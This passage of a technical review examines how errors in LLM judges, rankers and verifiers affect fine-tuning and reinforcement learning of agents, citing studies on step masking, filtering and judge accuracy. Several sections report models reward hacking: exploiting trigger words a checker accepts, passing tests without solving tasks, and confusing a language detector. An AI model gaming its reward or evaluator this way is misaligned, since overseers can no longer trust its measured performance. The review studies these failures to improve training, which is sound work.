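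Averaging several rankings helps only if their errors are independent. If the reward model ranks trajectories higher for some irrelevant feature of their text, such as a confident ending, every ranking of the same candidates contains the same error, and so does the average.

| Error in the score | Quality of the best of 4 | Quality of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| Independent noise, one ranking | 0.73 | 1.25 |
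| Independent noise, average of four rankings | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| Shared bias of the same size, any number of rankings | 0.73 | 1.25 |

In a single ranking, equal amounts of bias and noise lower the quality of the chosen trajectory equally, but they affect the trained agent differently. If confidence varies independently of quality and counts equally in the score, the top-scoring trajectory of four is on average 0.73 standard deviations above the mean in quality and in confidence, and fine-tuning on it teaches the agent both. Random noise doesn't correspond to any feature of the text, so the agent has nothing consistent to copy across thousands of examples. More data therefore reduces the effect of noise, but it also leads the agent to learn a bias more thoroughly.

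Judges seem to share many of their errors. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Sun and colleagues' majority vote of their three best judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tended to fail on the same hard runs. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but a vote can't identify which one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites a similar result by Kohli, in which nine judge models amounted to only about two independent votes.

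These are verdicts on separate runs or answers, so rankers' errors might overlap less. It is also uncertain whether confident endings are the shared bias, because Li's experiment with agents' final messages found no effect.

### Bad steps inside good runs

Purity treats a run as entirely good or entirely bad, but a successful run can contain bad steps, as the Betts run does. If each step independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the probability that a ten-step run has no bad steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a run of 55 steps, the average length in OSWorld-Pro, the probability is about 6%.

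Independence is a strong assumption, and errors probably cluster in difficult tasks. If half of the tasks had no errors and the other half had a 10% error rate per step, the average rate would still be 5%, but about 67% of ten-step runs would be clean overall, and only 35% would be clean on the difficult tasks.

A bad step, such as the 1982 query in the Betts run, stays in the input of every later example even if developers replace it as a training target. They could delete the step from the record, but later steps would then refer to events missing from the agent's history.

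### Masking the bad steps

A simpler remedy keeps the bad step in the history but doesn't train the agent to write it. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, did this with coding agents by giving each step a weight in the loss, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces:

loss = −Σ w_t log π(a_t | c_t)

Here a_t is the agent's output at step t and c_t is everything before it. Ordinary fine-tuning sets every weight to 1. A weight of 0 masks a step. If only the mistaken step is masked and the agent later recovered, the model still learns the recovery.

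To find the bad steps, the team at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to imagine the shortest correct solution and then label each step good, unnecessary or harmful. They masked only the harmful steps. The model had not been fine-tuned for this task and was not told whether the run had succeeded, so it resembles a zero-shot ranker, except that it labels single steps instead of comparing candidates. It also had more information than the 2023 ranker because it read the whole run, including what happened after each step. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660, or about 13 cents per run.

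The runs came from a stronger teacher model, which had failed on 61% of its tasks. Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on different selections and measured the share of problems it solved on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5 |
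| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9 |
| 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed runs, failed runs masked | 32.2 |
| The same 10,000 runs, all masked | 29.4 |

Training on the failed runs alone raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%. JetBrains Research's blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* attributes this to the strength of the teacher. Even from a failed run, the student can learn how a better model reads files, uses tools and reasons about the task. An agent that trains on its own runs has no better model to copy, so failed runs would probably help it much less.

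The team reports a gain of 1.3 points over training on successful runs only, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. But two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, and the team repeated the training only for the failed runs. In that comparison, both models trained with masking (29.8% and 29.5%) beat all three trained without it (28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%). This is better evidence that masking helps, by about one point.

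Masking the failed runs added 3.7 points when they were half of the data but only about one point when they were all of it. This is odd, because the effect should, if anything, have been smaller in the mixture. Differences between training runs may have inflated the 3.7-point gain.

The labels were not very accurate. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the human labels 58.6% of the time. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 57% of those steps were good, so labelling every step good would have agreed almost as often. The model found 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Masking the steps it called harmful would lower the share of harmful steps among the training targets from about 24% to 19%. If the gain from masking is real, removing even a small part of the harmful steps helps.

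The last row of the table suggests that masking every step that looks bad can lower the score. When Slinko and colleagues also masked steps in the successful runs, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, even though the judge had marked only 4.1% of those steps. Some of the drop may be training noise, but false alarms are a likely cause, since a step that looks like a detour in a successful run may have been useful. The score also fell in the 2023 pilot after people removed steps they considered bad. JetBrains Research describes a trade-off in how strict the judge is, since a lenient judge leaves harmful steps in the data and a strict one throws away useful ones.

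Masking steps in successful runs seems safer when the evidence of an error is objective. *SWE-Lego* chose which steps to mask with a text search for terminal error messages, ignoring errors from running tests or reproducing a bug. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise masked steps that caused formatting errors in successful runs. Fine-tuning on these runs raised a 72-billion-parameter model from about 11% to 20% on SWE-bench Verified, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of masking from the effect of training on successful runs. Neither method can catch a well-formed search query with the wrong year.

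Masking would let a zero-shot ranker avoid the forced choice. If the prompt allowed the ranker to reject all four candidates, the developers could keep the agent's step in the history but give it a weight of 0. Nobody has tested this combination.

### What filtering changed in practice

The purity formula predicts that filtering matters most when many runs fail. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on two sets of tasks for terminal agents. The easier tasks each involved one project, and a teacher model, Qwen3.7-Max, passed the tests on 72.3% of them. The harder tasks also required adapting code from a second project, and the teacher passed 49.2%. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B either on all of the teacher's runs or only on those that passed, then scored each version on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks. The figures after "±" are the spread between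 evaluation runs.

| Tasks | Selection | Runs | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 46.2 ± 3.9 |
| One project | All | 35,100 | 56.0 ± 3.3 |
| One project | Passed | 25,400 | 56.4 ± 2.6 |
| Two projects | All | 7,100 | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Two projects | Passed | 3,500 | 55.4 ± 2.7 |

Filtering made almost no difference on the easier tasks and added 2.2 points on the harder ones, which fits the prediction. But if the spreads are standard deviations over the six evaluation runs, the standard error of the 2.2-point gain is about 1.4, not counting variation between training runs. Filtering may well have helped, but this experiment can't establish that. It is clearer that the smaller, filtered sets were at least as good as the complete ones.

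The verifier here was much closer to an answer key than to a ranker. For each task, an agent wrote a set of software tests, a program ran them on the finished work, and a run counted as good only if it passed them all. Such tests can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair faulty test suites rejected a correct solution. Some of the runs that Wu and colleagues discarded may therefore have been good, which would make filtering look less useful than it could be. We can't tell from these results what effect a prompted ranker's choices would have had.

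The choice of agent that produced the training runs mattered far more than the filter. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 35,800 publicly available runs by various agents, its average score over two agent programs fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. When they instead trained it on new, unfiltered runs of the same tasks by Qwen3.7-Max, the score rose to 52.1%. A ranker that selects among an agent's own samples can't make up for a difference of that size.

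Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) came closer to self-improvement without labels in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*. They had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt WebArena's 812 tasks, then discarded every run that ended in an error or an unreadable command, or in which the agent declared the task impossible or gave no answer. Of the 58 remaining runs, 43% had succeeded, compared with 7% of all runs.

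The filter rejected about 96% of the failures, a higher failure recall than any prompted judge reached in Sun and colleagues' main test. But because so few runs had succeeded, 33 of the 58 runs it kept for training were still failures, and its overall accuracy of 92% was below the 93% that rejecting every run would have given. The filter also discarded more than half of the successes. Some of these may have come from tasks where "not available" was the correct answer, since an agent that always gives that answer solves 4.7% of WebArena.

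Fine-tuning on steps from the 58 runs raised the success rate from 7.1% to 8.9%, and adding tasks and solutions that the model had invented raised it to 9.4%. At 8.9%, the agent completed 14 more tasks than before, with a standard error of about 11 if the two evaluations are treated as independent. Patel and colleagues evaluated the agent on the same tasks that had supplied the training runs and didn't train on unfiltered runs for comparison, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed. The agent's success rate also stayed far below the 43% success rate of the runs in its training data, so the purity of the training data is a poor predictor of the trained agent's success rate.

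A filter changes the amount and variety of the data as well as its purity. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied this effect in linear regression, where they could work out the error mathematically. In their setting, a fitted model generates new answers with added noise, and a perfect verifier accepts each answer within a distance δ of the truth. A smaller δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them.

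When the new data updated only some of the model's parameters, the prediction error first fell and then rose as selection became stricter (smaller δ). When it updated all of them and the added noise was large enough, stricter selection kept reducing the error. If the model's original errors were larger than the added noise, the verifier mostly accepted answers to questions that the model could already answer well. Linear regression is very different from a language model agent, but the last result resembles what happened in the pool of easy and hard tasks, where most of the accepted runs came from the easy half. Even a perfect judge would have this effect if it filtered runs one at a time.

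### Errors that follow a pattern

Two training sets with the same share of failed trajectories can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which failures they contain. A judge can be especially harmful if it accepts the mistakes the agent makes most often. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, created an extreme version of this case by replacing the correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers the model had produced. They then trained the model with GRPO, so it received a reward whenever it repeated the wrong answer.

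Earlier researchers had used the same kind of data and found that it did surprisingly little damage. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed these, average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the right ones, because it was already likely to produce the wrong ones. Its outputs also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make and does little to encourage other answers. Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original model, by up to 6.1 points.

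A prompted ranker could create the same problem if it makes the same factual errors as the agent, which is most likely when both are versions of one model, as in the 2023 search agent. The agent may then include a false claim in its answer, and the ranker won't mark it down. But Zhu and Kang's evaluator was a program that compared answers with a faulty key, and their model kept generating new answers during training. One round of fine-tuning on a fixed pool of trajectories gives the agent less opportunity to learn to repeat a mistake.

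Gupta and Joshi argue that patterned errors like these differ from random ones, which mostly slow learning down. They cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without reversals. But Zhu and Kang's model lost about as much on the same benchmark, just over three points, when half of its answers were wrong. The two experiments used different models and training algorithms, so comparing them can't show which kind of error is worse at the same rate. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of agentic verification among the 58 studies they surveyed, so the evidence on patterned errors comes mostly from mathematics and short programs.

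*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives striking evidence that it isn't enough for training data to be mostly correct. The researchers collected about 15,600 runs from a teacher model, all of which had passed an automatic test. In about 1.2% of them, the teacher had passed the test without solving the task. The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on these runs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using the same test as the reward.

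After fine-tuning, the models almost never showed the bad behaviour, so a check at that stage would have found little wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the six models began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and soon did so in most of their runs. Neither had learned it from reinforcement learning alone. The other four showed it rarely or not at all, so a small share of bad runs doesn't always have this effect.

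Almost 99% of the runs in the training data were good, far better than any result in the table of judges. But the bad runs shared a behaviour that the later reward favoured, which gave reinforcement learning a more consistent pattern to reinforce than unrelated mistakes at the same rate would have. In a further experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 runs and varied the share of bad ones. The behaviour appeared earlier with 10% or 20% bad runs than with 5%.

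Removing the bad runs before fine-tuning kept the rate of the behaviour close to zero throughout the later training, and the resulting model solved more tasks than the models trained with any other remedy the team tried. But the team found those runs using an exact check of whether each task had been solved, which developers who rely on a prompted ranker usually don't have.

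## What happens when the ranker's errors feed back into training

When the trained agent produces the next candidates, either in another round of selection or continuously in reinforcement learning, the ranker's errors can affect which runs it sees next. This can't happen with a fixed pool of recorded runs. If the ranker wrongly favoured some habit in the first batch, the agent shows that habit more often in the second, and the ranker has more chances to make the same mistake. Its error rate can therefore rise even if the ranker itself doesn't change.

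### How much signal random errors leave

The simplest case is an evaluator that gives each run a reward of 1 or 0 and errs at random. FPR is again the share of failed runs it accepts, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of successful runs it rejects. A successful run gets an average reward of 1 − FNR, a failed run gets an average of FPR, and the difference is

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

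J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for a coin flip. GRPO's subtraction of the group mean leaves this difference unchanged, so after the division by the standard deviation the expected gap between the advantages of a good run and a bad one is

gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR

Here p is the share of runs that succeed and q is the share the evaluator accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues derived this gap for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). The table applies it to three of the judges that Sun and colleagues tested on computer tasks, for an agent that succeeds on 30% of its runs.

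| Judge | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | J | Advantage gap | Share of the perfect gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect evaluator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.18 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8 | 27.0 | 0.65 | 1.46 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 45 |

GPT-5.2 selected purer data than Opus 4.6 for a single round of fine-tuning. But group-relative training depends on the difference between the acceptance rates for good and bad runs rather than their ratio, and Opus 4.6 has the larger difference. Its errors do more harm on harder tasks. If only one run in ten succeeds, Opus 4.6 keeps 60% of the gap a perfect judge would produce, instead of 77%.

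A similar factor applies to a ranker, which compares runs instead of accepting or rejecting them. Suppose it prefers a good run to a bad one with probability a, and chooses at random between two runs of equal quality. If it compares every pair in a group of n runs, a good run wins on average n(2a − 1)/2 more comparisons than a bad one. The factor is therefore 2a − 1. At 70% accuracy, about the best that general-purpose models managed on pairs of agent runs, it is only 0.4.

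Rad and colleagues predict that a policy still learns when J is positive, but more slowly. At J = 0 it drifts, and when J is negative it gets worse. Gupta and Joshi report that their code generation experiments match the predicted direction, but that slower learning can also end in lower performance. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. J alone can't explain the difference between 16.0 and 14.6.

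The derivation makes two strong assumptions. One is that the chance of an error depends only on whether the run is good, and not on its content, its task or the other runs in the group. The other is that FPR and FNR stay the same as the policy changes. Even artificial noise doesn't always behave as predicted. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, one model tolerated reversed rewards on 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also cite work by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by three to five. J is best read as a rough guide to learning speed, and only for errors that the policy can't influence.

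### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that follow a pattern. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or output. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program checked every answer exactly, and the researchers altered its verdicts by simple rules, so they could track both the reward each model received and its true accuracy.

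Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When an altered checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and caught up. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector.

Systematic false positives did more damage. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy plateaued well below the normal level. In another test, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Final accuracy was 85.6% under correct rewards, 64.3% when the trigger was a polite opening word, and 0.6% when it was a word associated with programming.

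A high J before training does not rule this out. If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the trigger, the FPR is 1% and J is 0.99, higher than for any judge of agent runs in the earlier tests. But if the model starts with an accuracy of 20%, an ordinary answer gets an average reward of 0.2, while an answer with the trigger gets 1. Training therefore makes the trigger more common, the FPR climbs towards 100%, and J falls towards zero. Once every answer contains the trigger, all the rewards in a group are equal and the model can no longer learn from them.

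The two words had different effects because the models learned more than the words. The polite opening came with ordinary, mostly correct working. The programming word came with imitation code and an invented output, which replaced the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y)

The sum runs over S_t, the set of outputs that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage an output would get from a perfect checker. C is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. In tests with many short phrases, common triggers with a negative C led to collapse, and common ones with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative C faded during training. A rare trigger with a positive C could still spread, because the model learned it along with correct behaviour.

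A lower error rate can even make training results worse. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, half as many values passed, but the models ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. Accepting near misses on both sides had at least kept the answers centred on the right one.

Bringing back the exact checker for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. In most cases the trigger stayed in the outputs, now alongside correct working, so a developer who saw good accuracy might not notice that the other checker had become useless.

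These tests used a small arithmetic task with hand-written errors and no prompted judge. A real ranker probably has many weaknesses, most of them less reliable than a keyword rule. That may matter a good deal, because in the same study a trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited.

False negatives may also be more harmful than the arithmetic results suggest. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when language model judges tend to reject the same correct answers, the trained model learns to refuse instead of answering. A panel of judges does not remove the effect. An agent can avoid a format that a judge rejects and still answer correctly, but changing the format doesn't help when the judge rejects the correct answer in every form.

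### Which errors a policy finds

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey sorts the wider evidence in much the same way. The table groups the survey's results and lists the kind of evaluator used for each.

| Error | Usual effect on training | Evaluators behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score | Exact checkers with artificial noise |
| Systematic, but the policy can't trigger it | A gradual loss of accuracy, or almost none | Faulty answer keys and software tests |
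| Systematic false negative that the policy can avoid | Delay, sometimes a lower final score | Answer-checking programs |
| False positive that the policy can trigger | A plateau or collapse | Altered checkers, trained reward models, language model judges with reference answers |

The second row includes an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs. The reward during training rose by 8.4 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2. The policy had no general way to produce wrong programs that passed the tests, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. Errors of this kind probably occur with search agents too, for example when a ranker is wrong about one historical event.

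The last row includes judges much closer to a zero-shot ranker. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted as correct. In another, by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Both judges had a reference answer, so the lack of one didn't cause these failures. A ranker that reads several candidates together might notice an empty one, but only while the other candidates still have content.

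A ranker's weakness affects training only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured, before training, how often a judge accepted each kind of bad answer and how often the policy produced it. The kind that scored highest on the two rates combined was the first to be exploited in every run, while the judge's false positive rate alone predicted the first exploit in only one run. For example, if 20% of outputs contain a mistake that the judge accepts 30% of the time, 6% of all outputs earn a reward for it. A mistake that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in 1% of outputs earns a reward in only 0.9%. Testing a ranker on strange inputs therefore reveals little about its training risk unless someone also samples the policy to see how often it produces them.

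*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Gupta and Joshi define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias during training. They report that the policies in their study exploited six of eight artificial biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two. A short training run can therefore look safe only because it ended before the policy found a bias to exploit.

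### Phone agents trained on a judge's verdicts

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, an August 2026 study that Gupta and Joshi's survey omits, first measured judges on 931 recorded phone runs and then used three of those judges to train agents. Four agents produced the runs, which cover 289 tasks in 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each run, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussion. About 53% of the runs succeeded.

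The researchers tested six prompting methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and elaborate prompts didn't consistently help. Gemini 3 Flash got the best result with a simple prompt containing the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. GPT-5-mini reached 90.8% with the same prompt. Using 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, a clearer benefit than Sun and colleagues found on computers.

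On the runs that at least four of the five older prompting methods misjudged, GPT-5-mini's errors were mostly rejected successes (30 of 48), while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's were mostly accepted failures (71 of 78). Asking the models for their confidence didn't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones, because they reported high confidence at least 95% of the time.

The study also tested whether judges favour agents built on their own model, which would matter when one model both acts and ranks. Across all the prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was harsher on its own agent's failures, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. But with the simple prompt, GPT-5-mini accepted its own agent's failures about 11 points more often than expected. This is only weak evidence of a problem, as the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 21 points.

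In the training test, the researchers used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter phone agent on easy tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, with eight attempts at each task. The reward came from either AndroidWorld's own checking program or one of three judges with the simple prompt. The checking program then scored all the trained agents. In the table, J is calculated from the published precision and recall on the 205 recorded AndroidWorld runs, and the last three columns give the trained agents' success rates.

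| Reward | Judge accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | J | Easy tasks, best checkpoint (%) | All tasks, best checkpoint (%) | All tasks, final checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6 | 98.6 | 0.86 | 54.6 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 86.9 | 0.85 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 0.72 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 80.2 | 0.79 | 39.9 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

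Agents trained on more accurate rewards did perform better, but this is weak evidence of a general rule. Two of the three judges are equally accurate, so based on accuracy we can only expect that the third, GPT-5-mini, will produce the best agents of the three. That would happen one time in three even if the choice of judge made no difference. The checking program's lead is partly due to the same program also grading the agents.

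The small number of training runs is a bigger problem. The reported spread is over three evaluation seeds, and the computing time reported for each reward is about what one training run would take, so the results don't show how much a second run with the same judge would differ. On the full set of 116 tasks, each tried three times, the final agent trained with GPT-5-mini completed about 105 of 348 attempts, and the other two completed about 90 each. Randomness in training could easily account for that difference of 15 attempts.

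The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 trained a better agent than Qwen2.5-VL-72B because it accepted fewer failures, but they call the comparison suggestive, and the difference disappears at the final checkpoint. J doesn't predict the results. It is higher for Qwen2.5-VL-72B than for GPT-5.2, and it is nearly the same for GPT-5-mini and the checking program, although the agents trained with those two differed by nine points on the easy tasks. Still, this is the closest available test of using an untrained judge as the reward for an agent. None of the three runs ended in the near-total collapse seen in arithmetic, at least within 300 steps. The judges graded one trajectory at a time, so a ranker might do better or worse.

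### The 81% and 92% figures

Gupta and Joshi also report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a policy below its starting point, while judges at 92% or more improved it. These numbers may not be a reliable test for a new ranker, because they come from a narrow experiment in *VerifyBench* (2025). Yan, Jiang and colleagues trained a single model with three billion parameters on mathematics problems, using four language model judges and one checking program to supply the rewards in separate runs. The judges saw the reference answer and were told to compare the final results without checking the working.

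| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) | Accuracy on the hard version (%) | Accuracy without the reference answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 33.9 | 55.4 |
| math-verify (a program) | 67.0 | 76.0 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 72.4 | 74.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8 | 84.3 | – |

The study tested no judge with accuracy between 81.1% and 92.0%, so even in this setting a turning point could be anywhere in that range, or might not exist. The judges also differ in more than accuracy, and their measured accuracy depends on the test. Qwen3-4B scores 92% on the standard questions, 72% on questions where strong models disagreed, and 74% when it isn't given the answer. A ranker of open-ended agent runs normally works without the answer, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the 92%.

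The judges' J values give another reason to doubt that accuracy caused the harm. Half of the answers in VerifyBench are correct, so J equals twice the accuracy minus one, which is 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.22 for Llama-3.2-3B. Both values are above zero, so if the errors had been random, both judges should have improved the policy slowly. Either their errors followed a pattern, or they judged the policy's answers much less well than the benchmark's, or the decline was partly chance. Yan and colleagues say only that weaker judges "may even degrade" the model, and blame bias in the rewards.

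Other results don't fit a fixed accuracy threshold. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that less accurate ratings often trained better policies than more accurate verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained verifier that was far more accurate than math-verify on recorded answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The 81% and 92% figures describe one policy and a few verifiers, so a developer can't use them to approve a ranker with 93% accuracy or reject one with 80%.

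### Evaluators that lose accuracy as the policy changes

A ranker's accuracy measured before training applies to the old policy's outputs. The survey cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. That verifier resembles a zero-shot judge, but the experiment compared different models and involved no training. Li's finding that judges accept more failed patches from stronger coding agents has the same limitation. Both results suggest that a ranker could become less reliable as its agent improves, even if the agent never learns to exploit it.

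Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies to answer medical questions, using a prompted judge to mark each answer against a checklist. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but it was correctly applying a checklist that rewarded the wrong things. Other judges that saw no checklist still preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts.

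In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied repeated selection over several generations of simulated robots. In each generation, a robot arm tried to put objects in a basket, a classifier labelled the attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned the robot's policy on the attempts labelled successful. This is close to the selection loop for language agents, but the classifier was not zero-shot, because the researchers had fitted it to data from the task and kept updating it on its own labels. They also kept a separate measure of success that did not influence training.

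In one generation the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures because the robot had begun to leave objects at the edge of the basket, where they looked like successes. Across the runs, the classifier's false positive rate ranged from 0% to 23% in the first generation and from 0% to 100% in the last. In one run, an update that contained no failures left the classifier unable to recognise the next policy's failures. Even so, when the classifier selected which policies to keep, the final policies succeeded 21 percentage points more often on average than the starting ones, and in the first five generations it kept only one policy that was clearly worse.

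Huang and colleagues then gave the recorded attempts to four vision-language models that they had not trained for the task, and to one general robot reward model. The weights of all five stayed fixed, so the faulty update didn't affect them, and a zero-shot ranker has the same advantage. But three of the five accepted a larger share of the basket-edge failures than the classifier, which accepted 33%. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted the fewest, but it also rejected 31% of true successes. Fixed weights prevent an evaluator from being trained on its own errors, but the policy can still learn behavior that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

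The same study includes a driving experiment that looks more like ranking. A trained critic picked the best of 20 proposed paths for each recorded scene, and the policy learned to imitate the choice. In the six runs where the critic also decided which policies to keep, it kept three, and all three drove worse in a city outside the training data. Even training on the path with the highest true score lowered the policy's score in the new city after one generation, at each of three learning rates. A perfect ranker can only pick what works on the recorded cases, and an agent that trains repeatedly on the same 2,000 search questions might run into the same limit.

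### One round and several

Off-policy selection avoids this feedback in its first round. The agent produced its candidates before the ranker was used, so it can't have adapted to the ranker's weaknesses. A developer can also label a sample of the candidates by hand to estimate the ranker's error rate on that pool. The ranker's quality still matters in this round, but only through the data it lets in. Yan and colleagues tested this by sampling 64 solutions per mathematics problem from one model, filtering them with different verifiers, and fine-tuning another model on what remained. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b gave better results than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on VerifyBench is 73%.

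A biased ranker does some harm at once, however, and the harm compounds. Suppose 5% of candidates have an irrelevant habit, such as an overconfident ending, and the ranker always prefers a candidate that has it. If the agent copies the winners exactly, and f is the share of candidates with the habit, the share after the next round of choosing among four is

f_next = 1 − (1 − f)⁴

| Round | Candidates with the habit (%) | Winners with the habit (%) |
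|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 19 |
| 2 | 19 | 56 |
| 3 | 56 | 96 |

After the first round, the data would show a modest increase in one mannerism. By the third round, almost every trajectory would have it. The mannerism would spread more slowly in practice, because real rankers' preferences are weaker and fine-tuning copies imperfectly, but the two rounds that Aksitov and colleagues ran could be enough for a strong bias to show. In translation experiments by Gulcehre and colleagues, human raters preferred the result of the first round to that of the second, which is consistent with a bias that grows over rounds.

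Ranking has one protection that a yes-or-no reward lacks. Once every candidate has a habit that the ranker wrongly favors, the habit no longer helps any of them win, and the ranking depends on their other differences. This only works for habits that are either present or absent. If the ranker favors something with no upper limit, such as length, the longest candidate wins every round and the agent's trajectories can keep getting longer.

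Selection may also do less damage than GRPO because it fine-tunes on the winners and leaves the losers out. GRPO lowers the probability of honest attempts that lose to an exploit, which Egashira and colleagues identify as part of the cause of collapse. Honest behaviour still becomes rarer under selection as winning exploits replace it, and no experiment has compared the two methods with the same flawed ranker.

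A second round also gives developers evidence that they lacked in the first. If training on the ranker's scores has made the agent stop searching too early, its next answers will lack sources, and developers can see this by reading the new runs. The 2023 ranker would have scored the early stop well again, because its input did not include later steps.

How often the ranker scores new outputs therefore matters more than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. A judge such as RULER scores fresh groups throughout training, which gives the policy hundreds of chances to find a weakness, while a single round of off-policy selection gives it none. But errors in the selected data can still cause harm later. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a few bad runs in the training data did no visible harm until later reinforcement learning used the same faulty test as its reward. An agent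 trained on one careful round of selection faces the same risk if its developers then train it further with the ranker that chose its data.

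## What trained reward models and extra checks add

A developer who doesn't trust a zero-shot ranker can train a reward model to replace it, or they can keep the ranker and add checks. They can combine several judges, give the judge tools to inspect what the agent did, or test its criteria on questions with known answers. All of these options require extra work or compute that the zero-shot ranker was meant to avoid.

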